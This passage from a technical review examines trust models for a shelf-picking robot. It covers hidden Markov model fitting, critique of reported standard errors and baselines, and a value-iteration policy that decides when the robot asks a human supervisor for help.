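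The first step infers trust at every item from the person's whole record, using the current guesses. A forward pass computes $\alpha_t(s)$, the probability of the responses up to item $t$ together with trust level $s$ at that item. A backward pass computes $\beta_t(s)$, the probability of all later responses given trust level $s$ at item $t$. In the notation of the belief update, again leaving out the difficulty of the item:

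$$\alpha_{t+1}(s')=P(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_{t+1})\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t,e_{t+1})\,\alpha_t(s)$$

$$\beta_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_t,e_{t+1})\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(s')$$

The forward pass begins with the guess about initial trust, multiplied by the chance of the first response. The backward pass begins with $\beta=1$ at the last item, $T$. Together they give the probability that trust was at level $s$ at one item and $s'$ at the next:

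$$w_t(s,s')=\frac{\alpha_t(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_t,e_{t+1})\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_u\alpha_T(u)}$$

The second step treats these probabilities as fractions of a person and counts them. For an event $k$, such as a request on a hard item, the new estimate is

$$P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,k)=\frac{\sum_{t\in k}w_t(s,s')}{\sum_{t\in k}\sum_{u}w_t(s,u)}$$

where the sums cover every occurrence of that event in every supervisor's record. The human action model comes from the same kind of count. For example, the new reliance probability for wary supervisors on hard items is the expected number of times they relied, divided by the expected number of hard attempts they saw.

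An example shows what one request contributes. Suppose the current guesses are that trusting supervisors rely on the robot in 90% of hard attempts and wary ones in 40%, and that a request makes a wary supervisor trusting 20% of the time and never makes a trusting one wary. Before the request, the supervisor is equally likely to be trusting or wary. On the next item, the robot makes a hard attempt and the supervisor lets it carry on. For simplicity, the record ends there.

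| Possible history | Chance before the response | Chance of relying | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting throughout | 50% | 90% | 45% | 64% |
| Wary, then trusting | 10% | 90% | 9% | 13% |
| Wary throughout | 40% | 40% | 16% | 23% |

This request adds 0.36 of a wary supervisor to the denominator and 0.13 to the numerator, so on its own it would raise the estimate from 20% to 36%. If the supervisor had taken over, the request would have lowered the estimate to 4%. The new estimate is a weighted average over hundreds of requests, some of which raise it while others lower it.

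Baum-Welch's backward pass uses later behaviour to revise estimates of trust at earlier items. If someone takes over on the twelfth item, for example, it becomes more probable that they were already wary on the eleventh. During the task, a robot can only use the behaviour it has seen so far, so its belief about trust will usually be less certain than estimates made from a finished record.

Each round raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded responses under the fitted model, until it reaches a maximum. *Spin-qubit readout analysis based on a hidden Markov model* (2025), which uses the algorithm in physics, stops when a round adds less than 0.001 to the log-likelihood. However, *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (2015) warns that the algorithm can get stuck at a maximum that is not the highest one. Bengio and Frasconi ran their version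 from 20 random starts on each of seven artificial grammar tasks. On three tasks, only two or three starts led to a model that classified all the training examples correctly. Although the shelf model is small, it is still sensible to fit it from many starting guesses and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

The usual form of Baum-Welch is also practical only when the observations have a suitable distribution. Akash and colleagues used an extended Baum-Welch algorithm to fit their trust model to compliance, pooling three sequences from each of 196 people. The distribution of response times made the algorithm impractical for their workload model, so they fitted that model with a genetic algorithm, a general search method.

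### Why the robot asks at random

During data collection, the robot has to do things that a good policy might avoid. If it always asked on hard items, the records would contain no reactions to it attempting them, and the formula for the new estimate would divide zero by zero. If it never asked, the formula for the effect of asking would fail in the same way. The designer needs enough examples of every combination of choice and difficulty, with both trusting and wary supervisors, to compare them.

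Random asking also helps to separate the effect of a request from the effect of whatever prompted it. If a robot asks only just after it has failed, and trust tends to recover after a failure anyway, the estimated effect of the request may include that recovery. In principle, Baum-Welch can separate the two when the rule for asking depends only on recorded events, provided the model describes the effects of those events correctly. Random asking gives some protection when the model describes them wrongly, because requests then come at good and bad moments alike.

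Mangalindan and colleagues also vary the difficulty at random from item to item. They argue that the design of many older experiments, with one block for a reliable robot and another for an unreliable one, does not produce rich enough data to model how trust changes.

### What the first shelf experiment found

The researchers recruited 39 college students, most of them from outside engineering. To give the students something to lose, they told them they could earn up to \$15 depending on performance, but they paid everyone the full amount. They dropped six people for behaviour such as inattention, constantly checking a phone or failing to follow instructions. Some people may check their phones because they trust the robot, so these exclusions could have removed some of the most trusting supervisors.

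The other 33 each supervised 71 items, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help at random on 10% of easy items and 33% of hard ones. When it attempted an item and the supervisor did not step in, it succeeded 97% of the time on easy items and 75% on hard ones. The researchers fitted a single model to all 33 records and estimated a 0.82 chance that trust was high at the start. The other estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets.

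| Probability | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on an attempt, trust high | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.94 (0.02) |
| Relies on an attempt, trust low | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.43 (0.15) |
| High trust stays high after a success | 1.00 (0.04) | 1.00 (0.04) |
| Low trust turns high after a success | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| High trust stays high after a failure or takeover | 0.29 (0.19) | 0.67 (0.07) |
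| Low trust turns high after a failure or takeover | 0.00 (0.56) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| High trust stays high after a request | 1.00 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.06) |
| Low trust turns high after a request | 0.00 (0.34) | 0.13 (0.17) |

The error table marks the two reliance rows with the symbol for asking. Those errors must be for attempts, because supervisors always help when the robot asks. The symbol is probably left over from the 2023 paper, where the symbols had the opposite meanings.

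The human action model is the more reliable part of the results. On a hard item, reliance raises a 50% belief in high trust to 69%, and a takeover lowers it to about 10%. If the 0.43 estimate is moved up or down by one standard error, the belief after a takeover still falls between 8% and 13%. On an easy item, a takeover would reduce the belief to zero if the 1.00 estimate were exact, since a trusting supervisor would then never take over. Even an accidental touch of the joystick would make the robot rule out high trust, so a designer should replace estimates of exactly 0 or 1 with values slightly inside the range.

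The estimates of how trust changes are much less certain. They imply that a hard success often restores trust but an easy success never does. This seems to conflict with the table-clearing study, where moving the bottles first gave people a chance to gain trust. But the estimate for easy successes has a standard error of 0.09, so the true probability could easily be 0.05. At that rate, ten easy successes in a row would restore the trust of 40% of wary supervisors. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a useful cumulative effect.

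The failure estimates are hard to interpret because they mix failures with takeovers. In the model, a wary supervisor takes over on 57% of hard attempts and watches the robot fail on another 11%, so about 84% of the bad experiences in that row are takeovers. The 0.12 estimate is therefore weak evidence of how wary people react to seeing a failure.

### Whether asking repairs trust

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard item can restore trust because the robot seems cautious. This explanation is plausible, and it matters because, under the policy they compute from these estimates, the robot asks wary supervisors for help partly to rebuild trust. But the estimate of 0.13 is smaller than its standard error of 0.17, and a rough 95% interval runs from zero, which would mean no repair, to 0.46.

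The comparison with other events weakens the case further. Low trust turns high with probability 0.13 after a request and 0.12 after a failure or takeover, and nobody would conclude that failures repair trust. Both numbers could reflect recovery that happens anyway, or errors in the model. A hard attempt appears to do more for a wary supervisor than a request does. The supervisor lets the robot try and sees it succeed in $0.43\times0.75=32\%$ of attempts, and the other 68% end badly, so the overall chance that trust turns high is

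$$0.32\times0.64+0.68\times0.12\approx0.29$$

The evidence that asking for help protects trust is better. When the robot asks for help with a hard item, high trust stays high with an estimated probability of 1.00, with an error of 0.06. When the robot attempts a hard item itself, a trusting supervisor loses trust about 10% of the time, once failures and takeovers are both included.

Much of the information in the requests is lost because nobody knows for certain who was wary when the robot asked, or who was trusting afterwards. The 33 supervisors received about 330 requests on hard items. The fitted probabilities and the random schedule imply that supervisors were in low trust on about 27% of items, so roughly 90 of these requests went to wary people. If the researchers could have observed trust directly, 90 cases would have given a standard error of about 0.04. The reported standard error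 is 0.17, which is what they would get from only four cases where trust was observed.

### The printed error formula

The standard errors come from the shape of the log-likelihood around its maximum. If it falls away steeply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter well. If it is nearly flat, a wide range of values fits almost as well. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian and written $H$, measures this curvature. Mangalindan and colleagues print the errors as

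$$e=\sqrt{\operatorname{diag}(-H)}$$

This formula gets the relationship backwards, because greater curvature would produce a larger error. The standard formula takes the inverse of the matrix first:

$$e=\sqrt{\operatorname{diag}\big((-H)^{-1}\big)}$$

*Maximum likelihood estimation of hidden Markov models for continuous longitudinal data* (2021) describes the same calculation in words, giving standard errors as the square roots of the diagonal of the inverse information matrix. For example, suppose the only parameter is the probability of an event that happens in 50 out of 100 visible cases. Then $-H$ is $100/(0.5\times0.5)=400$. The printed formula gives an error of 20, which makes no sense for a probability, and the standard one gives 0.05.

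The published errors are mostly small for common events and large for rare ones, as they should be, so the researchers probably used the inverse in their calculation and left it out only from the written formula. They attribute the largest errors to rare events. The robot failed on easy items about 36 times in the whole experiment, roughly once per supervisor.

Even with the right formula, the errors are approximate. The error for low trust after an easy failure is 0.56, but a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The method assumes that the log-likelihood peaks at the estimate and falls symmetrically on both sides. This assumption fails when the estimate is at the edge of the possible range, and eight of the 16 estimates in the table are 0 or 1 to two decimal places.

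Error estimates from the Hessian can also be too small. *Confidence intervals for hidden Markov model parameters* (2000) compared three methods on simulated series of more than 100 steps, and found that intervals from a numerically approximated Hessian were mostly too narrow. The other two methods, likelihood profiling and the bootstrap, were slower and gave similar intervals. The shelf records have only 71 steps each, though there are 33 of them. *Separating States in Astronomical Sources Using Hidden Markov Models* (2024) recommends the bootstrap for small samples, where it can correct bias as well as estimate errors.

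For the shelf experiment, a bootstrap would simulate 33 new supervisors from the fitted model, refit all the probabilities and repeat this many times. The spread of the results would show how uncertain each estimate is. A variant draws 33 people at random from the real participants, allowing repeats, and refits the model to their complete records. This would be more informative here because it also reflects differences between people, which the pooled model leaves out.

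### What changed since the nine-person pilot

The 2023 pilot provides a rough check. Mangalindan and colleagues ran the same kind of task with nine people, again with 71 items each. The robot was a little better at hard items, with a success rate of 83%, and asked for help on 40% of them. The estimates for hard items appear below, beside those from the later experiment.

| Hard items | Pilot, 9 people | Later experiment, 33 people |
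|---|---|---|
| Relies on an attempt, trust high | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Relies on an attempt, trust low | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Low trust turns high after a success | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| High trust stays high after a failure or takeover | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Low trust turns high after a failure or takeover | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| High trust stays high after a request | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Low trust turns high after a request | 0.44 | 0.13 |

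The reliance probabilities are almost identical in the pilot and the later experiment, but the trust dynamics are very different. In the pilot, users with high trust always lose it after a bad experience on a hard item, while in the later experiment they keep it two times out of three. The estimated benefit of asking for help falls by more than two-thirds.

The pilot's hidden state also mostly reflects how the last hard attempt went, rather than a lasting attitude. A hard success always makes it high. A hard failure or takeover changes it from high to low, but if it was already low, there is a 30% chance that it becomes high. With the 2024 estimates, trust can remain high through several failures, so the same label describes a more stable state.

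Pooling data across participants could explain some of the instability. Mangalindan and colleagues noticed that some people lost trust more easily than others and often intervened even on easy items, which the pooled estimates failed to capture. Suppose that some supervisors always take over on hard items, others never do, and nobody's trust changes. A model with two trust levels fitted to all of them could still produce a "low trust" state that rarely turns high, because it would treat differences between people as changes in trust. With nine participants, one or two unusual people could shift the estimates considerably.

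### Whether the hidden state is trust

Baum-Welch finds two states that differ in how people behave, and the researchers call the state in which people rely on the automation more "high trust". To check this label, Mangalindan and colleagues asked the supervisors in the larger experiment to rate their trust in the automation from 0 to 10 after each shelf. They then compared each rating with the model's probability of high trust at that point. Because they had not used the ratings to fit the model, agreement between the two is evidence that the state is related to trust.

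The median probability of high trust rises with the rating. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the medians, where $r$ is the rating:

$$P(\text{high trust})=\frac{0.8849}{1+e^{-1.184(r-2.932)}}$$

The curve gives 0.46 at a rating of 3, 0.81 at 5, and 0.88 at both 7 and 10, so the model hardly distinguishes between people who trust the robot fairly well and people who trust it completely. Nobody gave a rating below 3, and the curve's midpoint is at 2.9, so the whole lower half of the S-shape is extrapolation. The survey therefore provides the least support for the low-trust state, where the model's estimates are also least certain.

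Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, meaning that the two map one-to-one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* draws the same conclusion from a similar curve through medians, based on the ratings of 15 people in a medicine-delivery task. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a rising logistic curve is one-to-one whatever the data look like, so fitting one cannot test whether the relationship is. In the shelf study, a curve with three adjustable parameters was fitted to only eight medians, one for each rating from 3 to 10. The small fitting error of 0.065 measures the distance between the curve and those medians and leaves out the spread of individual estimates around each median, which was larger for ratings in the middle of the scale.

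A one-to-one relationship would let someone recover a person's rating from the model's estimate, or the estimate from the rating. Medians can rise steadily even when the estimates for neighbouring ratings overlap too much to allow this. They can also rise because of differences between people. If supervisors who intervene often also tend to give low ratings, the medians will rise even if the model misses every change in each person's trust.

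Both measures also depend on the robot's performance. The belief update in Mangalindan and colleagues' paper depends only on events, such as successes and takeovers, and people presumably consider the same events when they rate their trust. A simple count of recent bad experiences might therefore match the ratings just as well. A stronger test would compare the model with such a count, using people whose data were not used to fit it, and check whether the model's estimate rises and falls with each person's own ratings.

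The supervisors also rated how much they relied on the automation, and the median answer follows the line $0.63r+3.27$. Reported reliance therefore changes less than reported trust, which fits Lee and See's view that the two are related but distinct. Comparing the model's estimates with both sets of ratings would be useful, because the model infers its hidden state from reliance. If the estimates match the reliance ratings more closely, "willingness to let the robot work" would be a more accurate name for that state than "trust".

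### Ratings, behaviour and bodily signals

Ratings are the most direct measure of an attitude, and they simplify estimation. With a rating after every event, as in the table-clearing study, a researcher can fit the trust dynamics by ordinary regression instead of Baum-Welch. But people use the scale differently, and repeatedly asking them about trust may change how they think about the robot. Ratings also usually stop when the study ends, whereas behaviour still provides evidence once the robot is at work.

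Physiological measures, such as skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity, can be recorded continuously without questioning the person. They could in principle reveal unease that the shelf model cannot detect, while a supervisor is still letting the robot carry on. However, they also respond to effort, movement and surprise, and a supervisor steering the arm with a joystick will show signs of all three, whatever they think of the robot. The sensors must be fitted and usually calibrated for each person, so they suit a laboratory study better than a full working day in a shop.

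A designer can combine these measures. During data collection, the IOHMM could include the rating after each shelf as a second output, with its own probabilities under high and low trust. Baum-Welch would then fit the hidden states to both people's behaviour and their ratings. The ratings would help identify the wary supervisors, whose behaviour the shelf experiment measured least precisely. The deployed robot could still update its belief from behaviour alone. To check whether the hidden state should be called trust, the researchers would then need ratings from people whose answers they had not used to fit the model.

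## Computing when to ask a supervisor for help

The 17 estimated probabilities describe how supervisors behave, but they don't determine which action the shelf robot should take. Mangalindan and colleagues therefore add a score for each item, compute the policy that maximizes the total score, and test it on a new group of supervisors.

### What each outcome is worth

| Robot | Supervisor | Result | Points |
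|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Relies | Object collected | 3 |
| Attempts | Relies | Collision or dropped object | −4 |
| Attempts | Takes over | Supervisor collects the object | 0 |
| Asks | Helps | Supervisor collects the object | 1 |

The last two rows have the same physical result, but the team earns a point only if the robot asked first. Mangalindan and colleagues gave unrequested takeovers zero points so that supervisors would interrupt only when they expected a failure.

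The supervisors knew the scores and had instructions to maximise the total. Someone who thinks the robot has a chance $q$ of succeeding should let it carry on if

$$3q-4(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if } q>\tfrac{4}{7}\approx57\%$$

The robot succeeded on 75% of the hard items that supervisors let it attempt. A supervisor who knew this would take over only after noticing something unusual about an item. In the fitted model, wary supervisors take over on 57% of hard attempts, so most of these takeovers are disuse. By asking for help, the robot therefore works around distrust that its record does not justify.

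The calculation of when to ask for help assumes that the supervisor is free to help and always succeeds. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* adds a second task that the supervisor must also attend to.

### Value iteration over beliefs

Replacing trust with the robot's belief about it turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, because the belief is fully observable to the robot. The MDP's state consists of the belief $b$ that trust is high, the difficulty of the current item, and whether the last experience was good or bad. Mangalindan and colleagues also count requests for help as experiences, classing them as good on hard items and bad on easy ones, because supervisors expect the robot to handle easy items alone.

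For a hard item, the chance that the supervisor relies on the robot is an average of the two reliance estimates, weighted by the belief:

$$\rho(b)=0.94\,b+0.43\,(1-b)=0.43+0.51\,b$$

With the belief update that the paper prints and a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices have these values:

$$Q_{\text{ask}}(b)=1+0.99\,\bar V(0.13+0.87b)$$

$$Q_{\text{attempt}}(b)=1.25\,\rho(b)+0.99\Big[0.75\,\rho(b)\,\bar V(0.64+0.36b)+\big(1-0.75\,\rho(b)\big)\,\bar V(0.12+0.55b)\Big]$$

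Here $\bar V$ is the value of starting the next item with a given belief, averaged over whether that item is easy or hard. The expressions inside $\bar V$ are the beliefs after a request, a success, and a failure or takeover. The 1.25 is the average score for a hard attempt that the supervisor allows.

Value iteration solves these equations by repeatedly improving a guess. The researchers divide the belief range into a grid, and the computer starts with a rough value for each grid point, such as zero. In each sweep, it computes the value of both choices at every point and keeps the higher one as the guess for the next sweep. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error by at least 1%, so about 460 sweeps are enough to cut it to a hundredth of its original size.

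In the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with an easy item. On a hard item, it asks unless it puts the probability that trust is high above about 0.73. The last experience does not change the choice, because it affects the supervisor only through trust, and the robot's belief about trust already takes it into account.

Mangalindan and colleagues found the single threshold by computing the policy. They leave it to future work to determine which properties of a robot guarantee a single-threshold policy.

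### The threshold without looking ahead

A much simpler robot, one that considers only the present item, arrives at nearly the same rule. If the supervisor allows a hard attempt, it earns on average

$$0.75\times3-0.25\times4=1.25$$

A takeover earns nothing, so an attempt is worth $1.25\,\rho$ when the chance of reliance is $\rho$. Asking is worth 1. The two are equal when $\rho=1/1.25=0.8$, and the belief that gives this chance of reliance is

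$$b=\frac{0.8-0.43}{0.94-0.43}\approx0.73$$

On easy items, an allowed attempt is worth $0.97\times3-0.03\times4=2.79$ points. Even a wary supervisor allows 97% of these attempts, so an attempt is worth about 2.7 points, far more than the one point for asking.

The published threshold can therefore be computed without planning. A robot whose model treated trust as fixed would ask for help at the same beliefs, because a supervisor with low trust will probably interrupt, and the robot would then lose the point. Mangalindan and colleagues describe the policy as building trust by asking when trust is low. Asking may well have that effect, but the threshold doesn't depend on it.

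The same calculation with other rewards shows how much depends on that point. In general, the robot should attempt the item when the chance of reliance exceeds

$$\rho^*=\frac{R_{\text{ask}}-R_{\text{takeover}}}{R_{\text{allowed}}-R_{\text{takeover}}}$$

where each $R$ is the average score for that outcome. If a takeover earned half a point, $\rho^*$ would fall to 0.67 and the belief threshold to 0.46. If it earned a full point, like a request, the robot would attempt every hard item however wary the supervisor was. A designer who adapts this model should therefore work out how much worse an unrequested takeover really is. The difference may be large if the supervisor has to stop a moving arm in a hurry, and small if they can step in at leisure.

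The rule is also more robust when stated in terms of reliance than in terms of trust. The value 0.8 depends only on the scores and the robot's success rate, but converting it into a belief also depends on the behaviour of wary supervisors, which is poorly measured. The belief threshold rises to 0.79 if their reliance on hard items is one standard error lower than estimated, and falls to 0.61 if it is one standard error higher.

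### Why planning mattered more in the 2023 study

Mangalindan and colleagues used milder scores in the 2023 pilot, with 2 for a success and −3 for a failure, and a robot that succeeded on 83% of hard items. For this pilot, the one-step answer differs from the published threshold.

| Hard items | 2023 pilot | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for an allowed attempt | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Chance of reliance needed | 0.87 | 0.80 |
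| One-step threshold for the belief | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Published threshold | about 0.75 | about 0.73 |

When its belief is between 0.75 and 0.84, the pilot's robot attempts hard items even though asking would immediately score slightly more. At a belief of 0.8, the chance of reliance is 0.85 and an attempt is worth 0.98 points, which is 0.02 less than asking.

The estimated trust dynamics explain what the robot gains from a hard attempt. In the pilot, the attempt has a 71% chance of success, which makes trust high for certain. The next hard attempt is then worth 1.09, comfortably more than a request for help. If the attempt ends badly, the robot can be almost as sure that trust is low, and it switches to asking.

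A request for help makes a wary supervisor trusting with probability 0.44 and a trusting supervisor wary with probability 0.06. If the robot's belief that the supervisor is trusting starts at 0.8, one request raises it to 0.84. Because each request can also lose trust, repeated requests can never raise the belief above 0.88, where an attempt is worth only 1.02.

The attempt is worse for trust than the request. From a belief of 0.8, the probability that trust will be high at the next item is 0.74 after an attempt and 0.84 after a request. The attempt is still worthwhile because the robot learns from the outcome which kind of supervisor it has and can then adapt. Solving the pilot model for hard items alone, with easy ones treated as pauses in which trust does not change, gives a threshold of about 0.77, close to the published one.

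In the later study, the same two effects are present but nearly cancel. From a belief of 0.73, a success raises the printed belief only to 0.90 and a bad experience lowers it to 0.52, so the robot learns less from the outcome about what to do next. Requests also look better than they did in the pilot because, in the estimated model, a trusting supervisor never loses trust after one. By a rough calculation, the long-run values of attempting and asking differ by only about a hundredth of a point for beliefs between 0.65 and 0.75, so an error of a few hundredths in the threshold would hardly matter.

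### How one takeover changes the belief

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.8 that trust is high. It attempts a hard item and the supervisor takes over. Trusting supervisors do this 6% of the time and wary ones 57% of the time, so the corrected belief is

$$\tilde b=\frac{0.06\times0.8}{0.06\times0.8+0.57\times0.2}\approx0.30$$

The robot then allows for the effect of the bad experience on trust:

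$$b'=0.67\times0.30+0.12\times0.70\approx0.28$$

The printed update, which leaves out the correction, gives $0.67\times0.8+0.12\times0.2=0.56$. Other outcomes from the same starting point compare as follows.

| What happens on the hard item | Next belief, full update | Next belief, printed update |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor takes over | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Supervisor allows the attempt and it fails | 0.61 | 0.56 |
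| Supervisor allows the attempt and it succeeds | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Robot asks for help | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The update as printed treats a takeover and a failure alike because the model gives both the same effect on trust. But a failure is evidence that the supervisor was willing to let the robot try, while a takeover is evidence that they were not.

Both 0.28 and 0.56 are below the threshold, so the robot asks for help with the next hard item either way, but it keeps asking for longer from 0.28. Each request moves the belief from $b$ to $0.13+0.87b$. From 0.56, the robot makes four requests before it tries a hard item again. From 0.28, it makes seven or eight, if we ignore the little it can learn from easy items in between. Seven or eight requests are a large share of a session with 20 hard items.

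The robot regains confidence that the supervisor trusts it only because the model assumes a request has a 0.13 chance of restoring trust, a figure that is poorly measured. If the designer set this chance to zero and kept the same threshold, the robot would keep asking for the rest of a short session, even if the supervisor had become happy to let it try.

The policy is simple enough to state without beliefs. The robot starts the session with a belief of 0.82 that the supervisor trusts it. After a bad experience on a hard item, that belief cannot exceed 0.67, even if the robot was certain before. The robot therefore attempts hard items until something goes wrong, asks for help with the next few, and then tries again. The belief determines only how many items it asks for help with before trying again.

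### Testing the policy on new supervisors

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 20 new people for a second experiment. Each supervised the robot twice, once under the trust-aware policy and once under a trust-agnostic one, with 20 easy and 20 hard items each time. Half started with each policy. The researchers excluded two people for the same reasons as in the first experiment, which left 18.

The trust-agnostic robot attempted every item. Its designers derived this rule from the average takeover rate in the first experiment, which was 18.5% on hard items. At that rate, attempting a hard item is worth $1.25\times0.815=1.02$ on average, compared with 1 for asking. The designers also computed a policy that ignores item difficulty, and it made the same choices.

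| | Trust-aware | Trust-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 84 | 69 |
| Trust Perception Scale after the session (0 to 100) | 72.1 | 66.4 |
| Average trust rating after each shelf (0 to 10) | 7.71 | 6.68 |
| Average reliance rating after each shelf (0 to 10) | 7.62 | 7.66 |

The difference in score has a p-value of 0.0007. The researchers also report that the trust-aware robot collected more objects by itself and was interrupted fewer times.

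They name MATLAB's `ttest2`, a test for two separate groups, but the same 18 people produced both sets of scores. A paired test would have compared each person's scores with the two robots. If people who score well with one robot also tend to score well with the other, the unpaired test understates the evidence, so this choice probably did not create the result. The paper also reports medians for the score, whereas a t-test compares means.

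### A narrow choice of baseline

The trust-agnostic robot chose to attempt hard items by a margin of 0.02 points. It would have asked for help with all of them if the takeover rate had been above 20%. The first experiment estimated this rate at 18.5% from roughly 660 hard attempts, with a standard error of at least 1.5 percentage points, so a different sample of supervisors could easily have reversed this choice.

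In the 2023 pilot, by contrast, the trust-agnostic robot asked for help with every hard item, because an allowed attempt was worth only 1.15 and the average supervisor allowed too few of them. The two studies therefore compare the trust-aware policy with robots that behave in opposite ways, although both describe the comparison robot as optimal and trust-agnostic.

By the model's figures, a robot that asked for help with every hard item would have been almost as good a baseline in the second experiment as the one that attempted everything. Over 20 easy and 20 hard items, it should average about 75.5 points, against 76 for the other. Its scores would also have varied much less, since asking for help always earns a point. Including it would have shown whether people respond to a robot that asks at the right moments, or to any robot that asks when the work is hard.

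### A larger gain than the model predicts

The first experiment's success rates put a ceiling on the average score. If supervisors never interfere, an easy item is worth 2.79 points and a hard one 1.25, so a session averages at most

$$20\times2.79+20\times1.25\approx81$$

This assumes, as the model does, that supervisors cannot tell which attempts will fail. The trust-agnostic robot should average about 76, so if the success rates were the same in the second experiment, no policy could beat it by more than about 5 points. The observed gap was 15 points, and the trust-aware median of 84 is above the ceiling.

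The expected gain is even smaller when the estimated trust dynamics are included. With a supervisor who certainly trusts the robot, a hard attempt is worth 1.175 points, only 0.175 more than asking. Over the whole session, a robot that could observe trust directly would gain about 2 points, while the published policy, which has to infer trust, should gain about 1.

Chance could explain part of the discrepancy. A failure in place of a success lowers the score by 7 points, and random failures and takeovers alone would give trust-agnostic session scores a standard deviation of about 14 points. With 18 people, the difference between the two medians would typically vary by about 5 points from one experiment to the next. That variation could widen a real gap, but it probably couldn't turn a 1-point difference into a 15-point one.

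The number of objects collected is just as hard to reconcile with the model. The trust-aware robot sometimes asks for help instead of attempting a hard object, so it should collect fewer of them by itself. Based on the published estimates, it should collect about 7 out of 20, and the trust-agnostic robot about 12. Mangalindan and colleagues report that the trust-aware robot collected more. Either supervisors took over from the trust-agnostic robot far more often than in the first experiment, or the robot happened to fail less often in the trust-aware sessions.

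If supervisors took over more often, the trust-aware policy may work better than its model predicts. In the first experiment, the robot asked at random on a third of hard items, so nobody worked for long with a robot that never asked. People may lose patience with such a robot faster than the estimated trust dynamics predict. If the robot instead failed less often, the score is weak evidence about trust. Counting attempts, failures and takeovers under each policy would separate these explanations.

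### What supervisors reported

Participants filled in 14 items of the Trust Perception Scale before the experiment and after each session. This standard questionnaire covers how often a robot will be reliable, make errors, follow directions and so on. The average score was 64.6 beforehand, 66.4 after the session with the trust-agnostic robot and 72.1 after the session with the trust-aware one. The trust-aware score was significantly higher than both the starting score and the trust-agnostic score (p = 0.034 for each). Both p-values can be recomputed from the published variances if the test is again unpaired.

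The largest difference on the questionnaire was in how much of the time participants thought the robot would communicate with people, which they rated at 39 for the trust-aware robot and 28 for the trust-agnostic one. The trust-aware robot talked to them whenever it asked for help, and the other never asked. The overall result does not depend on this item, because the remaining items still favour the trust-aware robot by about 5 points on average, and people rated it as more consistent and less prone to errors.

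The model also does not account for the difference in these ratings. Under the model, trust should be high about three-quarters of the time with both policies, because asking preserves trust better than attempting does but restores it more slowly. The reported difference is some evidence that requests help trust more than the first experiment could establish, but either the requests themselves or the better results could have caused it.

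The ratings after each shelf are less clear. Trust was about a point higher with the trust-aware robot, but reported reliance was the same with both. The policy is supposed to work by making people rely on the robot more, and this could still have happened on each attempt despite the equal ratings. People rated how far they had actually used the automation, and a robot that hands over some of the hard items gives them less automation to use. The takeover rate per attempt would measure reliance directly.

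Mangalindan and colleagues also ran a test in which six people received \$10 plus a bonus that depended on the team's score. They earned \$13.18 on average. The trust-aware robot again scored higher and won more trust. This is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but six people are too few to estimate its size well.

### The five-person evaluation in 2023

In a separate test of the pilot's policy, five people each supervised two sessions of 17 easy and 17 hard items, one with the trust-aware robot and one with a trust-agnostic robot that asked for help with every hard item. Three of them started with the trust-aware robot. The median score was 57 with the trust-aware robot and 51 with the trust-agnostic one.

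A score of 51 is the most the trust-agnostic robot could earn, with 2 points for each easy item and 1 for each request. At least three of the five sessions must therefore have been perfect, which is plausible when the robot succeeds on 97% of easy items. To score higher than 51, the trust-aware robot had to succeed on hard items. Each success gains 1 point over asking and each failure loses 4, so a score of 57 could mean six successful hard attempts and no failures.

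As in the larger experiment, the trust-aware robot scored above the highest average possible under its own model. With the pilot's success rates, an easy item is worth at most 1.85 points on average and a hard one 1.15, so the ceiling for 17 of each is 51. In so small a group, a lucky run of attempts is enough to explain the result. A larger evaluation could remove much of this luck by fixing in advance which attempts will succeed and using the same list for both robots.

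## Allowing for helpers who are busy, absent or mistaken

The single-task threshold of 0.73 assumes a supervisor who has nothing else to do, answers every request and always retrieves the object. Real helpers have their own work, leave their desks and sometimes make mistakes, so a robot may need to estimate how useful a person's help will be as well as how much that person trusts the robot. Some papers call both "trust". Here, trust means only the person's attitude towards the machine, and the person's availability, willingness and accuracy are estimated separately, because someone who distrusts a robot may still be an excellent source of help.

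### A supervisor with a second task

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava give the shelf robot's supervisor a second task. While the robot works on one screen, the person uses a mouse on another to keep the cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. The tracking score is five seconds divided by the time taken, as a percentage. A score of 75% or more earns the team half a point when the ball moves at normal speed and a quarter of a point when it moves slowly. The shelf task is scored as before.

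Eleven students each supervised 60 items, half of them hard, while the robot asked for help at random. They rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale after every item, which allowed the researchers to model trust as a continuous number, $T$:

$$T_{t+1}=0.92\,T_t+e_t+v_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the effect of what happened on item $t$, and $v_t$ is random noise with a variance of 0.22. Because the equation keeps only 92% of the old trust, trust can fall even after an event with a positive effect. The last two columns give the average change from two starting points.

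| Event | Effect, $e$ | Change from trust of 4 | Change from trust of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, easy item | 0.76 | +0.44 | +0.20 |
| Failure, easy item | −0.38 | −0.70 | −0.94 |
| Request, easy item | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Success, hard item | 0.78 | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Failure, hard item | −0.43 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| Request, hard item | 0.52 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Takeover | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.68 |

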